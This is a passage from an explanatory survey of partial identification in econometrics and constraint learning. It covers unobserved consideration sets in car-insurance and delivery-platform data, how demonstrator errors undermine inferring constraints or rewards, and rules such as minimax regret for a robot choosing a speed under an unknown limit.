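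Molinari applies the same mathematics to incomplete data. When a survey records only a person's income bracket, the observer has a set of possible incomes for that person, just as an observer who can't see the choice set has a set of possible choices.

### What car owners' deductibles reveal

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 American households buying car collision insurance. The insurer offered five deductibles. A deductible is the part of each claim that the household pays itself, so a lower one means more cover and a higher premium.

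| Deductible | $100 | $200 | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 1.1% | 15.2% | 13.7% | 65.4% | 4.6% |

The researchers knew the price of each deductible for each household and estimated the household's chance of a claim, which averaged 8.8 per cent a year. They did not know which deductibles a sales agent had quoted, or whether a household with few savings had ruled out the $1,000 deductible without considering it. They assumed that every household considered at least three deductibles.

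The unknown preference was risk aversion, which can be expressed as the amount a household would pay, above the average loss of $100, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. For a household with average risk aversion, the 95 per cent confidence limits on this amount were $62 and $307. At the 25th percentile of risk aversion, the lower limit was less than half a cent, so at least a quarter of households may have been practically indifferent to risk.

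Two stricter models produced much narrower ranges from the same data. One assumed that all choice sets of a given size are equally likely, and put the average household's figure between $115 and $117. The other gave each deductible its own probability of entering the choice set, independently of the others and of the household's tastes, and put the figure between $211 and $216. Both ranges lie inside the wide one, but they don't overlap. The first model also puts the 25th percentile at $86 to $88, while the method that assumes only a minimum size puts it at no more than $78, so the data contradict the assumption that produced the first model's narrow range.

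The researchers could also bound the choice sets by adding the assumption that the size of a household's choice set is unrelated to its unobserved risk aversion. Under this assumption, at least 76 per cent of households must have left one or two of the five deductibles out of consideration, and at least 11 per cent must have left out two.

Much of the evidence for this comes from the $200 deductible. Every household paid the same extra premium to go from $250 to $200 as to go from $200 to $100, although the second step buys twice as much cover. Suppose each step costs $5 a year. A household that cares only about average cost prefers $200 to $100 if its chance of a claim is below 5 per cent, and prefers $200 to $250 if the chance is above 10 per cent. Both can't be true, so $200 is never its best option. The same holds for practically every household at every level of risk aversion the researchers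 allowed. Yet more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. A household better off with $100 or $250 could still choose $200 if nobody had quoted it the better option.

The other evidence concerns prices. If every household considered every deductible, high deductibles should be more popular among households with higher premiums and lower risk. The opposite was true in 3 per cent of comparisons between groups of households. A stricter test, which uses more of the model's assumptions about risk, failed in 15 per cent of comparisons.

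These results reflect the combination of assumptions more than attention alone. A household that considered all five deductibles and carelessly picked $200 looks the same in the data as one that never saw the better alternative. When Barseghyan and colleagues added random noise to households' valuations, the bounds on risk aversion barely changed if the noise was small. Once the noise's standard deviation reached half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data were compatible with everyone being indifferent to risk.

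The researchers chose a minimum of three because it is the highest the data allow, and so the closest to the usual assumption that everyone considers every option. But a minimum of two would fit the data equally well and give wider bounds. The assumed minimum can greatly affect the results. In simulations with 101 options, raising it from 10 to 90 greatly narrowed the range of possible preferences. Anyone using the method therefore needs a reason for the minimum that doesn't come from the observed choices, such as a rule that agents must quote at least three prices.

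### Observing the choice sets

The most direct way to recover a single answer is to find out which options people had. Barseghyan and colleagues list several attempts to do this, including surveys of which coffee brands people know, records of web browsing before online book purchases, and inventories of vending machines. Each kind of data covers only part of the choice set. An inventory shows what was in the machine but not what the customer noticed, and a survey depends on people remembering which brands they thought about. Even with these gaps, collecting such data is the most believable route, because it replaces an assumption about people's options with a measurement.

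But it can mislead if the options people see depend on what they like. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform in a city with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, each preferred by half the customers. A second, expensive sushi restaurant that nobody likes best then joins the platform. The platform shows it to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers but only 10 per cent of the pizza lovers.

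The short and long menus go to people with different tastes, and nobody's choice depends on the menu. An analyst who sees every menu and every order finds that the first sushi restaurant gets 10 per cent of orders on the short menu and 90 per cent on the long one, and could wrongly conclude that the expensive restaurant makes the cheaper one more attractive. Wang proves that if menus may depend on tastes in this way, rational people with different tastes could produce any pattern of choices.

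The remedy is to use both how often each menu appears and what people choose from it. Here, each menu goes to half the customers.

| | Chose the first sushi restaurant | Chose the pizzeria |
|---|---|---|
| Short menu | 5% of all customers | 45% |
| Long menu | 45% | 5% |

Everyone saw the first sushi restaurant and the pizzeria, and half of all customers chose that sushi restaurant. It would therefore get exactly 50 per cent of orders if the whole city saw the short menu. If the whole city saw the long menu, it would certainly get the 45 per cent who chose it from that menu, but the 5 per cent who chose it from the short menu might have preferred the expensive restaurant, which they never saw. Its share would then be between 45 and 50 per cent, so adding the expensive restaurant can't have increased it.

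These bounds need no assumption about how the platform picks its menus. To get a single answer in general, Wang adds data from several cities with different tastes and makes two assumptions: that the platform follows the same rule in every city, and that it bases its menus only on what it expects a customer to choose from each one. The first assumption is plausible for a company that runs one system everywhere, but it fails if the company tests different rules in different cities.

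### Variables that shift one thing and not the other

When nobody has recorded people's choice sets, researchers can instead use something that changes those sets without changing tastes. In the earlier example, where 20 per cent of people choose c, everyone might know about c and 20 per cent like it best, or everyone might like it best and only 20 per cent know about it. Suppose an advertising campaign makes everyone aware of c, and its share rises to 40 per cent. If the campaign changed nobody's tastes, 40 per cent of people like c best, and half of them knew about it before.

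Even this doesn't determine how many people knew about c in total. The 60 per cent who like something else better would not have chosen c even if they knew about it, so anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of people may have known about it before the campaign. We can narrow this range to 50 per cent only by assuming that awareness was unrelated to taste.

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that a variable affects choice sets but not preferences, or the reverse. The studies that Barseghyan and colleagues review usually need one of each kind, and some are easier to believe than others. A study of personal computers assumes that advertising affects which models people know about but not how much they like them, which is doubtful when advertising aims to persuade. A study of English hospitals assumes that distance affects which hospitals a doctor offers but not which of them the patient prefers,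 but patients may prefer a closer hospital because they have to make the journey. A study of electricity customers makes a more plausible assumption, that bad service from the current supplier prompts people to look around but doesn't affect which supplier they then choose. Even so, a customer who has had bad service may start to care more about service.

A variable that shifts only preferences can also help. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, point out that if a subsidy is large enough that almost everyone prefers c to the alternatives, the share who take c is the share who consider it. If demand levels off at 70 per cent however cheap c becomes, 30 per cent of people never considered it. In effect, the subsidy makes the constraint bind for everyone. The method works only if the subsidy doesn't draw attention to c, but people tend to notice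 when something is nearly free.

### Assumptions about how choice sets form

Researchers with neither records nor suitable variables can make assumptions about the process that produces the choice sets. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl use the way demand responds to prices. If people consider every product and their preferences meet certain conditions, raising one product's price changes demand for a second exactly as much as raising the second's price changes demand for the first. If the two effects differ, that suggests prices also affect which products people consider.

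Bhattacharya and Martin show that we cannot tell from the symmetry of demand responses alone whether people overlooked any options. In their counterexample, everyone considers all the options, but leftover money adds more to well-being for people who have the first product than for people who have the second. If it adds 50 per cent more, then raising the first product's price has a 50 per cent larger effect on demand for the second than raising the second's price has on demand for the first. Conversely, if leftover money is worth the same whatever people buy, responses are symmetric even when people overlook many products, provided that what they overlook doesn't depend on price.

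Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, use data on households that buy two kinds of car insurance to recover the whole distribution of risk aversion without assuming its shape. Their approach needs the prices of the two kinds to vary separately between households, because all the prices within one kind rise and fall together. It also assumes that a household has the same attitude to risk in both purchases, which is reasonable for two policies on the same car. The result depends most on the assumption that, among households that evaluate risk in the same general way, the deductibles a household considers are unrelated to how averse it is to risk. This is harder to accept, because one reason they give for limited choice sets is a shortage of ready cash, and a household that couldn't pay a $1,000 bill may well be more averse to risk.

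### Limited attention and changing menus

Changes in the menu also provide information. Suppose everyone ranks the options the same way and people differ only in what they notice. Let c now stand for leaving the shop without buying anything, which everyone can always do. In one common model, each product has its own fixed probability of being noticed, independent of the others. Two quite different explanations then fit the shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

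| | Everyone prefers a to b | Everyone prefers b to a |
|---|---|---|
| Share who notice a | 50% | 71% |
| Share who notice b | 60% | 30% |
| Share who choose a, b and nothing | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Share who choose b once a is sold out | 60% | 30% |

In the first story, half the people notice a and take it, and 60 per cent of the other half notice b, which is 30 per cent of the total. In the second, 30 per cent notice b and take it, and 71 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent notice a, which is about half of the total. Both stories fit the choices people make from the original menu, but their choices on a day when a is sold out can distinguish the two.

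This conclusion relies on the fixed, independent probabilities. Matias Cattaneo and colleagues assume much less in *A Random Attention Model* (2017). They still assume that everyone ranks the products the same way, but attention can take almost any form, as long as removing a product never makes people less likely to consider any particular set of the products that remain. Suppose a's share falls from 50 to 40 per cent when b is sold out. Removing b can't have reduced the share who chose a without considering b, so some of the original 50 per cent must have considered b and chosen a. Because everyone has the same ranking, everyone prefers a to b.

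If a's share doesn't fall when b is sold out, the weaker condition doesn't prove that people prefer a. In the first story, a's share stays at 50 per cent. If attention is independent, the sold-out days show that people prefer a. Under the weaker condition alone, the ranking stays open, because a preference for b also fits all of these choices if people are more likely to notice b when a is missing.

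Both models fail if people's tastes differ, as they did on the delivery platform. The models also require data on choices from many menus. Barseghyan and colleagues note that theoretical work on limited attention generally assumes that we observe choices from every possible subset of the options. With three products there are seven such menus, but with 17 there are 131,071, and such data hardly exist outside the laboratory.

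### Questions that do not require the choice sets

Some questions have an exact answer even when the choice sets are unknown. Bhattacharya and Martin study how much money people would need to be as well off after a price rise as before. They prove that demand alone determines the whole distribution of these amounts, provided that the price change doesn't alter which options people consider. The result holds however preferences and choice sets are related.

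If the price of c rises by 10, buyers who stay with c need 10 to be as well off as before, while those who switch need less. The share of people who need more than 4 is the share who would pick c if it cost only 4 more and everyone had 4 more to spend. Anyone who picks c under those conditions has as much money left after buying it as before the rise, and prefers this to any alternative they know of plus an extra 4. A payment of 4 would therefore not be enough for them if the price rose by the full 10. If 12 per cent would pick c under those conditions, then 12 per cent need more than 4. We don't need to know whether the other 88 per cent dislike c or have never heard of it.

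The proof doesn't show whether people dislike an option or don't know about it. For every model in which people overlook some options, Bhattacharya and Martin construct another in which people consider every option but value those options so little that they never choose them, just as a penalty can have the same effect as a constraint. Both models imply the same demand and the same losses from price changes, so someone assessing a tax doesn't need to know which is right. Someone planning to tell people about option c does, because the information would change their behaviour only if they had overlooked c.

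The assumption that prices don't affect choice sets often fails online, where shoppers filter out everything above a maximum price. If the price of c rises above a shopper's maximum, the shopper loses an option as well as money. The formula then gives only an upper bound on the share of people whom a given payment would compensate. A lower bound also requires a limit on how many people's choice sets shrink.

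### Precision and credibility

In each of these cases, a stronger assumption narrows the answer but is easier to doubt. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In the paper's example, three doctors' records, taken separately, put patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three doctors have patients with the same prospects, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the third doctor, whose range is the widest. But if that doctor has healthier patients, the narrow range is wrong, while each doctor's own range is still right.

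Like Molinari, Manski would therefore add assumptions one at a time. For car insurance, a reader who believes only that households considered at least three deductibles can accept a range of $62 to $307. If the reader also believes that households notice each deductible independently of the others, and regardless of taste, the range narrows to $211 to $216.

A single number makes a decision simpler than a range does, but the decision can be worse if the number is wrong. Many researchers still think a range is of little use. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski recalls that when he presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that clients need a single number. Manski considers several defences of this view, including simplicity and the claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He finds little evidence for that claim.

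The insurance figures show that a client who insists on a single number might get a confident answer that another model would reverse. Suppose an insurer wants to charge $150 above the average loss to cover the 10 per cent risk of losing $1,000. Under the model with equally likely choice sets, the household with average risk aversion would refuse, since it would pay at most $117, but under the model with separate probabilities it would accept, since it would pay at least $211.

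We cannot tell from a range of $62 to $307 whether the household would accept at $150, which is the best argument on Hausman's side. At $50 the same range is enough, because the household would accept wherever in the range the true figure lies. Whether a bound is too wide therefore depends on the decision as well as the data. Where it is too wide, Manski grants that nobody can show which choice is best, and that one can at most follow a reasonable rule for choosing under uncertainty. Someone who picked a single theory could claim to have found the best choice, but that claim would be no more secure than the theory.

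## What if the person makes mistakes?

People also choose badly among options they know about. A courier who walks the long way round a square because they are daydreaming leaves the same record as one who is obeying a rule. To tell the two apart, an observer needs a model of how the courier chooses, including how bad the courier's mistakes can be. Most of the results so far assume a demonstrator who always takes the best permitted course, or one whose errors follow a known random pattern. If that assumption is wrong, the observer may infer constraints that don't exist.

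### A limit on wasted effort

Chou and colleagues allow for some inefficiency in their 2018 method. They assume that the demonstrator obeys every constraint, but that the demonstration's cost may exceed that of the best permitted trajectory by up to a fraction δ. If the demonstration has cost c, the best permitted trajectory has a cost of at least c / (1 + δ), so any trajectory with a cost below c / (1 + δ) is certainly forbidden. A trajectory with a cost between c / (1 + δ) and c may be forbidden, or it may be permitted and the person missed it.

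Suppose a courier's start and goal are 8 metres apart, and a fence may run across the square halfway between them. The observer knows that nothing else can be in the way. The courier crosses the fence line 3 metres to one side of the direct route, walking two straight legs of 5 metres each. A walk with straight legs that crosses the line y metres from the direct route is 2√(16 + y²) metres long. It meets only one point that could be closed, so if the walk is certainly forbidden, the fence must be closed there.

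| δ | Walks that are certainly forbidden | Length of fence proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shorter than 10 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.1 | Shorter than 9.09 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | Shorter than 6.67 m | None |

Once δ reaches 0.25, the observer can't prove that any place is forbidden, because a courier who walks 25 per cent too far might take this detour across an open square. With δ at 0.5, even the direct walk of 8 metres is too long to count as evidence. For every δ, the observer can still prove that the place where the courier crossed the line is permitted, but only because people in the model can waste effort and can't break rules. If people sometimes break a rule by accident, a visit no longer proves that a place is permitted.

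The limit applies to the whole trip, so a detour reveals the least when it is a small part of a long walk. If the same detour belongs to a 100-metre trip and δ is 0.1, a shorter route proves that a constraint exists only if it saves more than 9.1 metres, and straightening the detour saves just 2. This problem doesn't arise for a perfectly efficient courier, because every short piece of the trip has to be efficient too.

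People can act inefficiently without making a mistake. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people whose demonstrations are slow and inefficient because of the control interface, a blocked view or limited physical precision. Suppose a joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. To reach a point 3 centimetres across and 4 up, the arm travels 7 centimetres instead of 5, and an observer who doesn't know about the joystick may infer an obstacle. Setting δ to 0.4 would prevent this, but it would also discard most of the real evidence. Adding the joystick to the known limits is better, because the observer then compares the demonstration only with paths that the joystick allows.

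### A person at the wheel

Chou and colleagues tested their method on human error in a driving simulator, where a person steered a car round a box and between some trees. If a drive had cost c, they treated every trajectory with a cost below 0.9c as certainly forbidden, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.11. Between 0.9c and c, the probability that a trajectory was forbidden fell linearly from 1 to 0. These probabilities follow from assuming that the best permitted drive is equally likely to have any cost from 0.9c to c. They are minimums, because a trajectory with a higher cost than the best permitted one can also be forbidden.

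The integer program requires definite labels, so each cell is instead given an estimated probability of being forbidden. The probabilities of the cells along a trajectory must add up to at least the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. A further criterion, such as a preference for smooth maps, then selects one of the maps that meet this condition. The resulting map had the largest mean squared error of all the experiments in the paper, which Chou and colleagues expected because some of the labels were likely to be wrong.

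We can't use the numbers to prove anything about a single cell. If a trajectory that is certainly forbidden passes through five unvisited cells, a value of 0.2 in each is enough to satisfy the condition. Wrong labels also come in batches, because every label from one drive depends on how inefficient that drive was. Sampling more trajectories from the same drive therefore doesn't average out the error, though recording more drives might.

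### Random errors and unseen actions

Under the soft-optimal model, errors can be any size, but large ones are rare. A soft-optimal courier takes each permitted route some of the time, so a route that never appears in the data is either forbidden or missing by chance. With enough trips, we can tell which.

If a permitted action has probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability that nobody sees it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

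| Chance on each trial | Unseen in 10 trials | Unseen in 100 trials | Unseen in 1,000 trials | Trials needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

The number of trials in the last column is roughly 3/p. A map has many places, so some will almost always go unvisited by chance. If 200 permitted cells each appear on 1 per cent of trips, about 73 of them will still be unvisited after 100 trips. A learner that picks the most probable constraint will forbid all 73. It would take about 830 trips to be 95 per cent sure of seeing all 200.

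Accounting for how common prohibitions are makes the observer more cautious. Suppose the observer starts with a 10 per cent probability that one of these cells is forbidden. That probability rises to only 23 per cent after 100 trips without a visit, and to 94 per cent after 500. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier method that similarly estimates a distribution over constraints but returns only the mean, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

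These calculations depend on p, which in turn depends on the reward and the assumed temperature. An action worth 5 less than its only alternative has a probability of 0.7 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 7.6 per cent at a temperature of 2. The chance of not seeing it in 100 trials is about one in two at the lower temperature and about one in 2,700 at the higher one. An observer who thinks people are more erratic than they are will therefore mistake actions they merely dislike for actions they are forbidden to take.

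### Errors with a pattern

Many human errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied reward learning from simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. When the learner knew the kind and degree of irrationality, the errors sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Assuming soft-optimal choice by default harmed inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did.

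In one of their examples, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the person plans further ahead concludes that the small reward can't be much smaller than the other. In constraint learning, the observer usually knows both rewards already, so it would have to explain the choice by inferring an obstacle on the way to the larger reward, even though the way is open.

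### Can behaviour alone separate goals from errors?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a person's errors and goals cannot both be learned from their behaviour without further assumptions. They represent all of a person's rationality and biases as a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A planner and a reward together explain the behaviour if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

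Their theorem states that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses the planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Watching the person perform many tasks doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can be wrong in all of them.

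Such a planner looks contrived, which is a reason to look for the simplest explanation instead. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. If a courier always walks round a square, one contrived explanation is that they want nothing and walk round it by rote. Another is that they are rewarded for doing exactly what they do, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward.

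These explanations are very simple. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into either of the contrived explanations, so in any reasonable programming language each contrived explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions. The explanation that a courier is competent and wants to get home quickly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the courier is perfectly incompetent and wants to be late.

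Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate or wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. If people do act on goals through imperfect reasoning, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might work the same way. But it could be only a few instructions shorter than the contrived explanations, and a different programming language could make one of those shorter instead.

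The theorem extends to constraints, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the observer knows the reward, as constraint learning usually assumes, but knows nothing about the planner except that it obeys the constraint. Every constraint that permits the observed behaviour is then possible, because the courier may have walked round a permitted place out of habit. The observer can still be certain that visited places are permitted, but can't prove that any place is forbidden. If the planner may also break rules by mistake, the observer can't be certain that visited places are permitted either. A learner that prefers the smallest constraint will always return no constraint, since errors can explain every detour.

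The theorem shows that an observer needs some assumption about errors, but it may not have to be a strong one. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough, given plenty of data. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Their agreement doesn't show that these assumptions are true, but it suggests that we could find them by studying how people judge one another.

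For constraints, a weak assumption can be enough. An observer who assumes only that couriers never walk more than 10 per cent too far can prove that 4.3 metres of the fence are there, without any theory of why couriers go wrong. The observer can also check the 10 per cent figure by measuring how far couriers walk across squares known to be open, but must still assume that they are no more wasteful when there is a fence.

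Evidence about how someone reasons can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, and have judged from his manner that he will win. She makes the same call either way, but someone who could follow her reasoning and knew what each step meant could tell which goal she had.

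### How wrong can the model of choice be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far people can depart from the assumed model before a learner infers the wrong reward. It studies environments without constraints. The learner returns a reward that explains the behaviour under its own model, but the person follows a different one. The learner's model is robust to this difference if every reward the learner could return has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter test requires every such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

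A learner that assumes optimal choice tolerates no error. The soft-optimal model tolerates much more. In its Boltzmann-rational version, the learner still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. On the stricter test, this version tolerates only a wrong temperature. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities on either test.

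Those tests don't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the error on a scale from 0, where the rankings are the same, to 1. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the error can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, a level at which the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. Small changes in the observed policy can also cause large errors, but Skalse and Abate later note that the proof of this covers only rewards so close to zero that the person hardly cares what happens.

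Not all of these results carry over to constraints. A wrong temperature is harmless in reward learning because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. An observer who knows the reward can't rescale it, so the error distorts the inferred constraint instead. Suppose crossing a square is worth 2 more than walking round. With no limit on crossings, a courier crosses on 88 per cent of trips at a temperature of 1, and on 73 per cent at a temperature of 2. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 and sees 73 per cent will infer a cap on crossings that doesn't exist.

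A wrong discount factor can also make an observer infer a constraint that doesn't exist, but only if the error is large enough. Suppose a courier can have a reward of 6 now or 10 in three steps, and takes the 6. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 values the later reward at 7.3 now and concludes that something is blocking it. If γ is really 0.8, the later reward is worth only 5.1 now, and the choice can be explained without a constraint. The observer's conclusion is wrong only if the courier's true γ is below 0.84. In reward learning, any error in the discount factor can matter. Skalse and Abate prove this using pairs of rewards that fit equally well under one discount factor but differ greatly under another. Knowing the reward rules out such pairs, but they can return when a learner fits a cost function, because costs can vary as freely as rewards.

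The optimal model still allows no mistakes, so a single needless detour by the courier is enough to "prove" a fence. Some mistakes are still allowed under the Boltzmann model. If people take the best permitted action most often, a courier who usually walks round, even though crossing is worth more, must face some limit on crossing. We can infer this without knowing the model's temperature, but we can't detect a cap that still lets the courier cross on most trips.

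### When no constraint fits

We can sometimes tell that a model is wrong because the identified set is empty. Suppose the courier takes the 10-metre walk round the supposed fence on Monday and the direct 8-metre walk on Tuesday. If the courier is perfectly efficient, the direct route must have been closed on Monday, but the courier used it on Tuesday. No fixed fence fits both walks, so either the fence changed or the courier made a mistake. If the fence didn't change, δ must be at least 0.25 to account for the mistake.

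Practical methods often suppress this warning. When a new demonstration passes through a cell previously inferred to be forbidden, Chou and colleagues drop the trajectory that led to that inference so that the solver can find an answer again. When Zhang and colleagues know the form of the constraint, they choose the parameters that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. This gives an answer even when no constraint fits exactly, and only the misfit shows that something is wrong. These are reasonable ways to keep a robot working, but anyone who relies on the constraint should also know how much evidence was dropped or how large the misfit was.

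When the reward is known, behaviour can contradict the soft-optimal model too. For the courier with four routes across town, the arcade was worth 1 more than the park. If both are open, the courier should take the arcade 2.7 times as often as the park, and closing other routes doesn't change this ratio. If the courier takes the two equally often over thousands of trips, no set of closed routes fits the data.

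If the reward is unknown, this check is no longer possible. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the Boltzmann model for some reward. Their results therefore concern models that can explain the behaviour perfectly and may still lead to the wrong reward. If the planner is completely unrestricted, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the identified set is never empty.

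A wrong model can also fit the data when the reward is known, if the person's errors are consistent. Suppose the courier always takes the same 10-metre walk out of habit. A 6-metre fence would explain every trip, however many the observer sees. Seeing another courier walk straight through the supposed fence would reveal the mistake. But if all the couriers learned the route from the same colleague, none of them would walk through it, and the observer would continue to infer a fence.

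## What should a system do when it has a set of constraints rather than one?

A robot van has to choose a speed on a road with an unknown speed limit, L. It has records of a driver who wanted to travel at 50 and did, so L is at least 50. No road in the country has a limit above 80, so every limit from 50 to 80 fits the records equally well. The van therefore needs a rule for choosing one speed given a set of possible limits.

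### Acting on one candidate

Suppose a learning algorithm returns a speed limit of 80 km/h when the true limit is 60. This constraint is too weak, and a van that drives at 80 breaks the law on every trip. If the algorithm returns 50 when the true limit is 80, the constraint is too strong, and the van obeys the law but drives 30 km/h slower than it could. Checking the constraints against the records reveals neither mistake, because both predict the driver's behaviour perfectly.

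A single learned map can include false constraints and also miss real ones. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, ran a greedy likelihood search on a simulated grid where actions had partly random results. The first five constraints the search chose were real, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The search also missed real constraints outside that area. The first three constraints raised the likelihood of the demonstrations sharply and the later ones raised it less, but a small gain doesn't show that a constraint is false, because the fourth and fifth were real.

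In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli observe that most reward-learning algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the identified set and then plan as if it were the true one. There is no reason to expect that choice to work well, and the user gets no estimate of how much performance it might lose.

Treating an estimate as the truth can lead to much worse choices, even when the only problem is estimation error. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, simulated a policymaker who sets the future path of interest rates. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best choice. In one version of the problem, a policymaker who took the estimates as exact had a median regret almost 8 times that of one who averaged over the uncertainty. In another version, it was 3 times as high.

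### Three rules for choosing a speed

Suppose that driving at speed s has value s if s is at most the limit L, and value V if it is above L. The van could follow at least three rules. The first picks the speed with the best worst-case value. The second, minimax regret, picks the speed with the smallest worst-case regret. The third, a Bayesian rule, gives each possible limit a probability and picks the speed with the highest average value. For the averages in the table, all limits from 50 to 80 are equally likely.

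| Speed | V = −100: worst payoff | Worst regret | Average payoff | V = 40: worst payoff | Worst regret | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | −100 | 160 | 6.7 | 40 | 20 | 53.3 |
| 65 | −100 | 165 | −17.5 | 40 | 25 | 52.5 |
| 80 | −100 | 180 | −100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With V at −100, all three rules give 50. The van's largest possible regret at 50 is 30, which occurs if the limit is 80. At the midpoint, 65, its regret can be almost 165, because if the limit is just under 65, the van gets −100 when it could have had almost 65.

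When V is 40, the rules select different speeds. The best worst-case payoff is still at 50, because any higher speed might yield only 40. For a speed s above 50, regret can reach s − 40 if the limit is just below s, and 80 − s if the limit is 80. Both equal 20 at s = 60, so 60 has the smallest worst-case regret. The Bayesian average payoff is also highest at 60.

Judging by the worst payoff requires no probabilities, and it suits cases where a violation would be disastrous. But it doesn't account for how much the van gives up. If V were 49, the rule would still choose 50, passing up a possible gain of 30 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, similarly prove that in a broad class of problems where a policymaker must choose between a new policy and the status quo, the rule keeps the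 status quo whatever the data show.

Minimax regret counts missed gains as well as losses, and it also needs no probabilities. One drawback is that it depends on the loosest constraint in the set. If the van's only information were that no limit exceeds 130, and V were 40, it would choose 85 instead of 60, so having less information about the limit would make it drive faster.

Minimax regret also sometimes requires choosing at random. With V at 40, the van can reduce its worst expected regret from 20 to 14.7 by choosing a speed at random between 54.7 and 80, with slower speeds more likely. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, in the problems they study, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret when the identified set is large enough, and all of them randomise for some data. They recommend the one that randomises least. In one of their examples, this rule randomises only when the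 estimated bounds include both benefit and harm, and not always then.

The Bayesian rule lets the van use evidence from elsewhere. Suppose nine in ten roads like this one have a limit of 80 and the rest have a limit of 50. Driving at 80 then scores 76 on average when V is 40, and 62 when V is −100. Both are better than the guaranteed 50 from driving at 50, so the van drives at 80 and breaks the limit on one road in ten. It would choose 50 only if V fell below −220. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the nine-in-ten figure comes from evidence, such as a survey of similar roads, or from a default setting in the software.

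Any finite V turns the constraint into a penalty. A van with V at 40 that chooses 60 will break the limit if the limit is below 60. If the limit is a true constraint, the van should stay at 50 unless it can find out more about the limit.

### The loss that no choice can avoid

Lazzati and Metelli put such decisions into a general framework for rewards. An application consists of the available choices x and a loss for each combination of a choice and a possible true reward r. The choices might be policies in a new environment, for example, with the loss measuring how far each one falls short of the best. The robust choice minimises the largest loss over the identified set:

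minimise over x: the maximum, over all r in the identified set, of loss(r, x)

They call this minimum the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that application. It is the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. If we apply this definition to the van's limits, with regret as the loss, the uninformativeness is 30 when V is −100. If the plan is to drive at 45, the same records have an uninformativeness of zero, because every possible limit allows that speed. The measure therefore depends on both the evidence and its intended use.

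Sometimes a system must pass on a single reward for another program to plan with. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best reward to pass on may lie outside the identified set. In one of their examples, only two rewards fit the evidence:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second possible reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A planner given the first reward takes action 1 and loses 1 if the second reward is true. A planner given the second reward likewise loses 1 if the first is true. Action 3 never loses more than 0.5, but neither reward makes it the best action. The system should therefore give the planner a reward that favours action 3, even though that reward contradicts the evidence. This holds even if every weighted average of the two rewards also fits the evidence, because none of them makes action 3 the only best action.

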